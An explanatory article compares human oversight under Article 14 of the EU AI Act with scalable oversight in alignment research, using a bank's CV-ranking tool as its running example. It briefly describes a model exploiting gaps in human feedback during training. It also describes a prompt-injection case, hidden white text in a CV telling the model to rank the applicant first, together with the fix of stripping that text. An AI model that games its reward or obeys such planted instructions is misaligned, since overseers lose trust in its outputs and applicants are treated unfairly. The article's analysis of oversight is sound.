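# Human oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act and scalable oversight in AI alignment research

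## What "human oversight" and "scalable oversight" mean

In the European Union's AI Act, human oversight means people supervising an AI system while it is in use. Article 14 requires it for high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates strictly because of how people use them or the products they are part of. Companies must build these systems so that a person can monitor them, interpret their outputs, overrule them and stop them. Scalable oversight is a research programme within AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers look for ways to supervise a model on tasks whose results people cannot judge reliably, mostly while the model is still in training.

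Human oversight and scalable oversight both involve people checking AI systems, and writers sometimes confuse the two. They differ in when the checks happen, who carries them out, and what those people are assumed to be able to judge.

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended it in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duties for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

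### From training to use

Suppose one company trains a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. A second company builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a bank uses the tool to hire staff.

The first company begins with pre-training, in which it trains the model to predict text in a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. The pre-trained model can continue almost any passage fluently. But *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that pre-training does not take into account what people think of the model's outputs. Given two fluent answers, one helpful and one useless, the model may favour either.

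Developers deal with this in post-training, which covers everything after pre-training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater, following written instructions, picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for two answers, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices. The developer then has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) write in *The History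 and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the learned model of human preferences "acts as a reward function".

Some methods shorten the process by dropping the reward model and adjusting the language model directly on the comparisons, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Others replace human feedback with feedback from another model. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did this for part of the work. In every variant, a judge, either a person or a model, evaluates outputs, and each verdict becomes a training signal (a label, preference or reward) that makes some outputs more likely in future and others less likely.

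Reinforcement learning from human feedback can be no better than the human judgments it relies on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) stresses that a reward model learns what people approve of, which need not be what is good, and that a model in training can exploit the difference. If raters miss a subtle error in a confident answer, that answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Raters also tire and hurry, and several of them may make the same mistake. Scalable oversight tries to improve their judgments before those judgments are used to train the model.

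The second company now takes the finished model, adds some instructions and an interface for uploading applications, and sells the tool. Human oversight happens at the bank, where a recruiter looks at each ranking and decides whom to invite. A recruiter who moves a candidate from twentieth place to third changes one list and perhaps one person's prospects, but not the model. It will rank the next similar candidate just as low unless somebody later collects such corrections and trains the model on them.

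Pre-training → preference training (*scalable oversight*) → building into a product → use (*human oversight*)

Real development is less orderly, since the company that builds the hiring tool may fine-tune the model itself, with its own raters, before selling the tool. A person's verdict still has different effects at different stages.

### System and model, provider and deployer

The AI Act separates models from systems at the point where a model becomes part of a product. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory passages that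 precede the Act's articles, adds that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. In the hiring example, the language model is therefore a model and the hiring tool is a system. In the Commission's preliminary view, an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text, usually counts as a system too, because it typically combines a model with some form of interface.

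Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, while general-purpose models have their own rules in a separate chapter of the Act. Those rules continue to apply when a model is built into a system. A company that only trains and sells a language model is therefore not subject to Article 14, even if its model is later used in a high-risk system.

The Act also distinguishes two roles. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The example has two providers, one of the model and one of the hiring tool. The bank is the deployer, and the recruiter it assigns to watch over the tool is the overseer. An organisation can hold both roles, as a bank would if it commissioned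 a hiring tool for its own use and ran it under its own name.

Article 14 makes the provider of the system responsible for the means of oversight and leaves the oversight itself to people at the deployer. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. Much of the work therefore happens before the sale, and paragraph 1 requires systems to be "designed and developed" so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This requirement concerns oversight of the system in use, not how the model learned.

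### Two definitions of scalable oversight

Later papers trace the term "scalable oversight" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The designers want the user to be happy with the office after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend a few hours on every training example. The designers therefore rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass those by pushing the mess under the rug. Scalable oversight is the problem of training the robot properly when the designers can do the long inspection only rarely.

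*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mainly proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small share of training episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The agent can ask for the reward where it would learn the most from it, or discover that a quick check predicts the result of a slow one. As a first experiment, the paper suggests a simple control task with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes, to see whether the agent learns nearly as quickly as it would if it always saw the reward. This approach assumes that a working check exists and that the designers only lack the time to use it in every episode. For example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot know what a clean office is, or can find out by asking someone.

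*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) gave the now dominant definition of scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The supervision can be labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to keep working after models reach broadly human-level performance. In one of the paper's examples, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The model has absorbed more medical research than any single doctor, along with a good deal of outdated or debunked material. More time would not help these people much, because they could not tell a sound answer from one that is only plausible.

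The 2016 definition concerns a shortage of human attention and the 2022 definition a shortage of human competence, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Methods that extend a few good judgements to many cases don't work where no person can make good judgements in the first place. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes a similar distinction, arguing that saving human effort is no longer the issue once an AI system is clever enough that people cannot tell whether it is deceiving them. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives both problems as reasons for scalable oversight. Frequent human evaluation is costly, and complex behaviour, such as summarising books or writing complex code, is difficult to evaluate.

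The older definition, which concerns a shortage of human attention, still applies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI-written code threatens to overwhelm human reviewers, even capable engineers, long before any of it exceeds expert understanding. They also know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They seem to mean protocols like debate, in which models argue for competing answers before a judge. If the term also covers using feedback from models in place of human raters, companies already use scalable oversight routinely.

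The line between scalable oversight and oversight of a model in use is not perfectly sharp either. Bowman and colleagues count any technique that lets people reliably "use or train" a model more capable than themselves, and the people in their own experiment questioned a finished model through a chat window without changing it. Other writers stretch the term further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes techniques by which less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones, so the overseer need not be a person. The legal paper *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes the aim of the research to be AI agents that monitor other AI agents, which they would do in operation. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) uses the term for a capacity for reflection and ethical judgement spread throughout society, which has little to do with the problem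 of training models.

Alignment papers also use the term "human oversight", and not always in the same sense. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses it for the work of raters during model training. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it in a sense closer to Article 14, for asking a person to approve an agent's risky actions before it takes them. They noted that such approval runs into the scalable oversight problem, since the agent may act too often or too fast for anyone to judge each step.

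### The aim of Article 14, and the two compared

Under Article 14(2), human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may emerge when people use a high-risk system for its intended purpose, or misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph singles out risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for such systems, which makes oversight one safeguard among several and in part a backstop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, takes a similar view outside the legal context. It treats oversight as one safety layer within a larger risk management structure, because oversight cannot deal with every risk.

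Neither research definition mentions harm to anyone in particular. Scalable oversight aims to produce a correct training signal so that the model does what its developers intend. A better signal can also make a model more capable. The Singapore Consensus warns that developers could use these methods to push capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor, a risk that a stop button on a hiring tool does not carry.

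Article 14 and scalable oversight differ most in how capable the human overseer is assumed to be. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits and to interpret its output correctly, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The drafters recognised that overseers can err, since the Article names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. But they assumed that a suitably equipped person can judge well enough to intervene, although, as Bodkin and colleagues observe, the Article does not specify how much understanding that takes. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where this assumption fails. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that, by definition, people struggle to evaluate performance on these tasks, which also makes it hard to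 verify that any given method has worked.

| | Human oversight (Article 14) | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An overseer: a person whom the deployer assigns | A judge: a person, a model, or a person with a model's help |
| When | While the deployer uses the system | Mostly during training or evaluation |
| On what | A high-risk AI system and its outputs in a particular setting | A model's sample outputs and, through them, its later behaviour |
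| With what power | To disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system; the model stays as it was | To make some outputs more likely and others less; no power over a decision in use |
| Assumption about the person's ability to judge | Good enough to intervene, if the provider supplies the means | Not reliable without help |

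## What Article 14 requires of high-risk AI systems

Article 14 sets one of the seven requirements for high-risk AI systems in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. The other six cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider must meet all seven before it puts a system on the EU market. Under Article 2, this also applies to foreign companies (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act).

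### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. These laws cover medical devices, toys and lifts, among other things. Or its provider may intend it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice among these uses.

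Both routes have limits. In the Omnibus, the European Union clarified that a component that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody. Under Article 6(3), a system for an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify for this exception. But the exception never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work, as a tool that ranks applicants does.

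The European Commission published guidance on these boundaries, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May 2026. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that it was more than three months late. The draft takes a broad view of employment systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026), when a system analyses applications in a way that may restrict access to jobs, the draft treats the analysis and the filtering as a single high-risk process. A vendor could therefore hardly avoid the high-risk classification by selling only the analysis and leaving the filtering to the employer.

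A human in the loop, meaning a person who makes the final decision after seeing the system's output, does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Annex III classifies systems by their intended use, so a system for analysing and filtering job applications is on the list even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Article 14 also mentions high-risk systems that only give recommendations for people to decide on. If human decision-making were enough to exempt a system, Article 14 would apply to few systems.

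The draft may still change. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, which does not seem to have appeared yet. Even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. The draft also covers only classification. As of May, the Commission had yet to publish guidelines on the requirements themselves, including Article 14, and the Omnibus has since required those guidelines to cover the deployer's duties too. For now, providers have to rely mainly on the text of the Act to work out what Article 14 requires.

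### Paragraphs 1 to 3: design, aim and measures

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, to be designed so that natural persons can oversee them effectively, though the Act does not define "effectively". A second AI system can help these overseers monitor the first but cannot replace them. Overseers do not have to approve every output. It may be enough for them to watch the system run and step in when something goes wrong, if that suits the risks.

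Recital 73 explains Article 14 in more concrete terms. Where appropriate, a system should have built-in operational constraints that it cannot override, and it should respond to its human operator. One such constraint would be a fixed limit on the dose that an AI-controlled insulin pump can deliver. The system should also guide the overseer in deciding whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties themselves.

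Paragraph 2 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it leaves out many risks a company would care about. If a hiring tool overlooks good candidates at random, the employer loses money, but Article 14 is aimed mainly at harms such as a tool overlooking women. Paragraph 2 also covers foreseeable misuse, so a vendor that can predict that recruiters will read only the first ten names, whatever the manual recommends, has to plan for that.

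How much is left for the overseer to catch depends on Article 9, which requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider identifies and estimates the known and foreseeable risks, then takes measures in a set order. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable. A vendor that knows of a fault it could fix therefore may not leave it in place and rely on a recruiter to catch the consequences.

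Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A system that suggests training courses to staff needs less oversight than one that helps to choose whom to dismiss. A system that acts on its own needs more than one that must get a person's approval first. The same triage tool may need stronger safeguards at night, when one nurse is on duty, than by day, when a full team of doctors uses it.

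Paragraph 3 accepts either built-in measures or measures for the deployer to carry out, but paragraph 1 and Article 9 make it difficult for a provider to leave everything to the deployer, since both start from the design of the system. A manual that recommended caution would not make a product compliant if the user had no way to overrule it.

### Paragraph 4: what the overseer must be able to do

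Paragraph 4 requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that enables the deployer's human overseers to exercise the five abilities it lists, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The first is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so that the overseer can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. The word "relevant" limits how much the overseer must understand. A dermatologist using a skin-cancer detector need not know how its neural network computes an output, but she does need to know if the developers tested it mostly on pale skin. Monitoring also depends on the interface, because a person can notice an anomaly only if the interface looks different when the system goes wrong.

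The second ability concerns automation bias. The provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the bias, but does not have to show that aware overseers resist it. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

Third, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean a 70% probability, the 70th percentile, or 70 points on the vendor's own scale, and an overseer who confuses these will intervene in the wrong cases. The requirement takes into account the interpretation tools and methods available, so a provider presumably does not breach the Act merely because nobody can yet fully explain how large neural networks reach their results.

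The fourth ability is to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal applies even to outputs that have already taken effect, so a caseworker who finds that a system has wrongly stopped a benefit should be able to restore it.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement adds little for software that sorts documents, but it is difficult to meet for a surgical robot, because cutting the power in the middle of an incision may be more dangerous than letting the robot finish.

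The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities. Paragraph 3 sets how strong the safeguards must be, and this phrase adjusts what an overseer must be able to do, but a provider will probably settle both in a single assessment. The provider might reasonably spend little effort on a stop button for a system that finishes its work in half a second, but it would have a much harder time justifying leaving out the ability to override the system's output.

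Article 14 is worded openly because it has to fit AI systems used in lifts, brain scans and job applications. The drawback is that the provider first decides how much oversight its own product needs. Article 8 narrows the choice a little by requiring providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The provider must also include its assessment of the necessary oversight measures in the technical documentation, so an authority that later disagrees at least has some reasoning to examine.

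### Paragraph 5: two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person by comparing, say, a face on camera with a database. The rule does not cover checks that only confirm someone's claimed identity, such as unlocking a phone. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

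Separate checks catch more false matches. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they judge independently, only one false match in 25 gets past both. If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and follows it, the rate stays close to one in five. The procedure described in Recital 73 is fairly flexible, however. The two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the logs to record both checks automatically.

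The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although wrong matches may do some of the worst damage in these areas. For searches made after the event, for example in recorded footage, Article 26 still prohibits law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. Somebody must therefore look at other evidence, though it need not be two people.

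### From the provider's instructions to the deployer's staff

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use. These must describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. They must also set out the Article 14 oversight measures, including technical features that help the deployer interpret the output and any measures the provider has left for the deployer to carry out.

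Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system in accordance with these instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to depart from a recommendation lacks the necessary authority, however well she understands the software. The deployer is otherwise free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's measures.

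The Omnibus relaxed the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which could be confused with the competence requirement in Article 26. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any individual's level. Article 26 did not change, so the people who oversee a high-risk system must still have the competence the job needs.

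Deployers must monitor the system as well as its individual outputs. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. They must report serious incidents immediately. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

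### The hiring tool, worked through

The tool that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III. Suppose 400 people apply to the bank for one job. The tool reads the CVs, gives each a score from 0 to 100 with a short explanation, and lists the applicants in order. The company that sells the tool, here called the vendor, is the provider of the high-risk system.

Under Article 9, the vendor first identifies what could go wrong. The tool might mark down career breaks, which would affect mothers more than other applicants, or favour fluent prose over relevant experience. An applicant might hide white text in the CV that instructs the language model to rank her first. The vendor can test for all of these problems and fix some of them, for example by stripping out invisible text before the model reads the file. Human oversight then has to address what remains. The Act does not prescribe particular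 features, so the following is one plausible design.

| The overseer's ability | What the vendor supplies | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Test results by type of job, a list of known weaknesses, a warning when a CV is unlike those in the tests | Trains recruiters on the weaknesses and follows up warnings |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the CV before the score | Has recruiters note their own view first |
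| Interpret the output | An account of what the score measures, with the CV passages that bear on it | Checks that recruiters do not read the score as a probability of success |
| Disregard or override | A list that recruiters can reorder, and no automatic rejections | Lets recruiters depart from the ranking without asking permission |
| Intervene or stop | A switch that ends the ranking and restores the order of arrival | Keeps a manual procedure ready |

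If the language model writes the explanations after producing the score, they may sound plausible without reflecting what drove the score. A vendor that presented them as the reasons for the ranking could make the recruiter more likely to misinterpret the ranking.

The vendor might also identify a measure for the bank to carry out, such as reading a random sample of the applications that the tool ranked low. Suppose the recruiter reads the top 20 anyway, and the tool has ranked 19 of the other 380 (5%) too low. Assuming she recognises a good application when she sees one, reading ten of the 380 at random gives her about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 19, and reading 30 gives her about an 80% chance. Article 14 sets no sample size, so the vendor has to propose one commensurate with the risk, and the bank has to give the recruiter enough time to read the sample.

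Most of the bank's other duties come from Article 26. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in deciding about them. If it also ranks its own employees for internal posts with the system, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. It must ensure that the data it controls, such as the job criteria it types in, are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Because the bank is a financial institution, it fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

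Articles 14 and 26 do not require the vendor or the bank to do anything about the language model's training signal. The vendor need not find out how the model company's raters compared answers, or whether they could tell a good assessment of a CV from a bad one. The bank need not collect its recruiters' corrections as training data. If the recruiter overrules the tool forty times for the same reason, the bank may have to report a risk and the vendor may have to correct the tool, but the vendor could change how it calculates the score or withdraw the product instead of retraining the model. Other provisions do cover some training data, for example if the vendor fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions. It is also debatable whether a badly trained model could ever permit "effective" oversight.

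Article 25(4), as the Omnibus amended it, requires the vendor and the model company to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other assistance that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The agreement might cover the model's known weaknesses with certain languages. Article 25(4) does not prescribe how the model must be trained.

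The roles change if the bank's recruiters rank CVs with an ordinary chatbot instead of a vendor's system. By giving a general system a high-risk purpose, the bank becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the design duties of Article 14. The chatbot company must then cooperate, such as by supplying documentation and information about known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank would have trouble complying because it controls little of the chatbot's design.

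### Who checks, and what a breach can cost

For most Annex III uses, including the hiring tool, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to check the system before it is sold. The provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. Within Annex III, notified bodies, the independent organisations that test products for compliance, currently have a role only for biometric systems. Products under Annex I go through their existing product procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements, so a notified body that assesses a medical device with a high-risk AI component would also check it against Article 14.

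Harmonised standards are meant to make self-assessment less subjective, since a provider that follows them can presume that it complies. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, including the draft on human oversight.

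After the sale, national market surveillance authorities supervise both vendor and bank. The Commission's AI Office instead supervises many systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the model company sold the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise that company, while national authorities would still supervise the bank.

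Providers can be fined for breaching Article 14 only through Article 16, which obliges them to make sure that their systems meet all the high-risk requirements. Article 99(4), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and applies the same ceiling to deployers that breach Article 26. The percentage gives the higher amount when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a bank with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. A small vendor with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €1.2 million. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover per day on a provider that, for example, refuses an inspection.

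### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Omnibus postponed the original general date of 2 August 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready, but Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. If the standard on human oversight is late again, providers will have to comply without it.

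Some products may never come under Article 14 in its present form. The Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, and the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit individual requirements, including Article 14, where the sector's own law protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

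If the vendor lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This exemption for systems already on the market extends to operators generally, so the bank's duties under Article 26 would not apply to that tool either. Replacing the language model inside the tool would probably count as a significant change, although the Omnibus does not set a threshold. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the exemption would otherwise apply.

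## Testing human oversight and what studies of overseers find

Article 14 requires effective human oversight, which depends on people as well as software. An inspector can see that a hiring tool has a stop button, but someone has to watch recruiters work or run an experiment to learn whether they notice when the tool ranks a good applicant 300th. The Act does not specify what evidence a provider needs, and European standards bodies are trying to fill that gap with a standard on human oversight. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people supervise automated systems, often with discouraging results.

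### What the draft standard covers

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. Their draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the page for the draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as intended mainly for providers and as covering all sectors, so the same clauses have to work for both hiring tools and insulin pumps.

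The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out in English on 7 August 2026. Anyone can read the table of contents for free, but DIN sells the full text, from €105.20. BSI also let people read the draft so they could comment on it. The table of contents shows which topics the drafters chose, but not how strict the requirements are.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories that the Act does not use: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Going by the names, retrospective review would include a recruiter reading a sample of last month's low-ranked applications, alert-triggered intervention would include a nurse responding when an insulin pump reports an implausible blood sugar reading, and continuous monitoring would include an operator watching a robot for a whole shift. The suitable type depends largely on how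 quickly a wrong output leads to harm. A bank can still invite an applicant whom the tool ranked too low last week, but a monthly review comes too late for a patient who has already received an overdose.

The drafters also considered cases in which people cannot keep up, with headings on the "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict", and the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention. For example, an AI system that helps balance an electricity grid may have to act within a fraction of a second, too quickly for an operator to approve each step. One of the headings on measures that the deployer carries out concerns limits on residual risk, which suggests that the drafters wanted to restrict how much risk a provider can pass on to its customers.

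The draft then lists four functions for the overseer: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. They correspond to the last two abilities in Article 14(4) and are the easiest part to test. A tester can enter a fictitious applicant and, after the tool ranks her 300th, move her to third place and check whether the change remains when the page reloads. To test reversal, the tester can send the applicant a rejection and then try to withdraw it. For a robot, the tester triggers the stop mid-movement and checks that the arm does not drop what it is holding.

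Automation bias is harder to test. The draft has separate headings for awareness of it and testing for it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 requires providers only to enable awareness, so a requirement to test would go further than the wording of the Act. A sound test would give one group of recruiters a set of applications with the tool's scores, some deliberately wrong, and a second group the same applications without scores. If the first group makes more mistakes than the second group on the applications with wrong scores, the scores are misleading them. However, the draft may ask for something much weaker, since its clause on automation bias takes up about a page at most, while the clause on remote biometric identification takes up more than two.

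No heading concerns the training signal. The only heading with the word "training" is about training material for "designated persons", the people who oversee the system. A sentence under another heading could still mention how a model learned, but the headings follow Article 14 closely and so concern the system in use.

### Where the standard stands, and what to do meanwhile

The public enquiry, the period for comments on the draft, closed on 7 October 2026. The standards bodies do not seem to have announced the result. In November, the *AI trustworthiness framework* page in StandICT.eu's online catalogue of standards still listed the standard under its draft number. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the key AI Act standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for the six most delayed drafts.

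According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed whether it accurately reflects the Act and had it cited in the Official Journal. So far this has happened once. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, on quality management, on 19 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers that follow this standard can presume that they comply with Article 17, on quality management systems. Following it gives them no such presumption for Article 14.

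In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). It matters who writes the standards and on what evidence, because they will settle questions that legislators left open, such as how thoroughly a provider must test for automation bias.

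An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also being drafted to give guidance on human oversight of AI systems. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German listing of the draft, gave 16 February 2026 as the deadline for comments. The standard may be useful to providers, especially those that also sell outside Europe, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

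Interim advice from Spain's supervisory authority for AI (AESIA, 2025) goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, using an insulin pump and a system that grants public aid as examples. It recommends that a person be present at some point in the process and that people be able to interpret the system's reasoning and results. It does not insist on a person in every decision, which it considers impossible or undesirable in many cases. But the less oversight people can exercise, the more verification and governance it expects. In the insulin pump example, a faulty sensor leads the pump to propose the wrong dose, no doctor checks the proposal, and the patient injects it.

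The guide is not binding, and AESIA intends to update it now that the Omnibus has passed and as the standards develop. It refers readers to Part 1 of the European series for human oversight, but this is already out of date because the May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. The guide also includes two quite different ways of checking oversight. One is a self-assessment questionnaire. The other, in a section headed "Awareness. Forced error", is probably planting mistakes to keep overseers alert.

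### Checklists and measured effectiveness

A provider could show compliance by completing a checklist or by measuring what overseers do. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, treat these as two ends of a scale. Their sample checklist, which an auditor could go through in an afternoon, includes whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI and has had adequate training, and whether a stop button exists.

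The hiring bank could tick all three items while its recruiters accept every ranking without reading any CVs. Adding items, such as a maximum length for oversight shifts or specific skills the overseer must have, would help a little. But the list has no natural end, and each new item describes a condition for good oversight, not the oversight itself.

Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which overseers supervise the system for a set period, and record whether they detect faulty outputs, step in when necessary and correct the outputs accurately. A provider could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score, and keep the one that helps overseers more. Langer and colleagues warn that such studies need experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that a result from one setting may not carry over to another. Nobody has settled how often a provider should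 repeat the tests. An update to the language model or a change of staff could invalidate earlier results.

Experimenters can only measure how many errors an overseer catches if they know which outputs are wrong. In hiring this is often unclear, because one ranking cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar obstacle to enforcement, because an authority that wants to prove automation bias has to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Experimenters can avoid the problem in their studies by planting errors, but only errors that everybody recognises, such as a score that belongs to another applicant.

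Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear result. Combining them seems sensible, but a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, as it would at the bank. It would be safer to base the decision on what is at stake, so that a system for choosing whom to dismiss is tested by experiment even when its paperwork is in order. Langer and colleagues warn that without an agreed test, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available.

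### When an overseer adds errors

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. An overseer checks all 1,000. She corrects 30 of the wrong ones (60%) and misses 20. But she also overrides 4% of the 950 right ones, which turns 38 correct outputs into errors. That leaves 58 errors, eight more than if nobody had checked.

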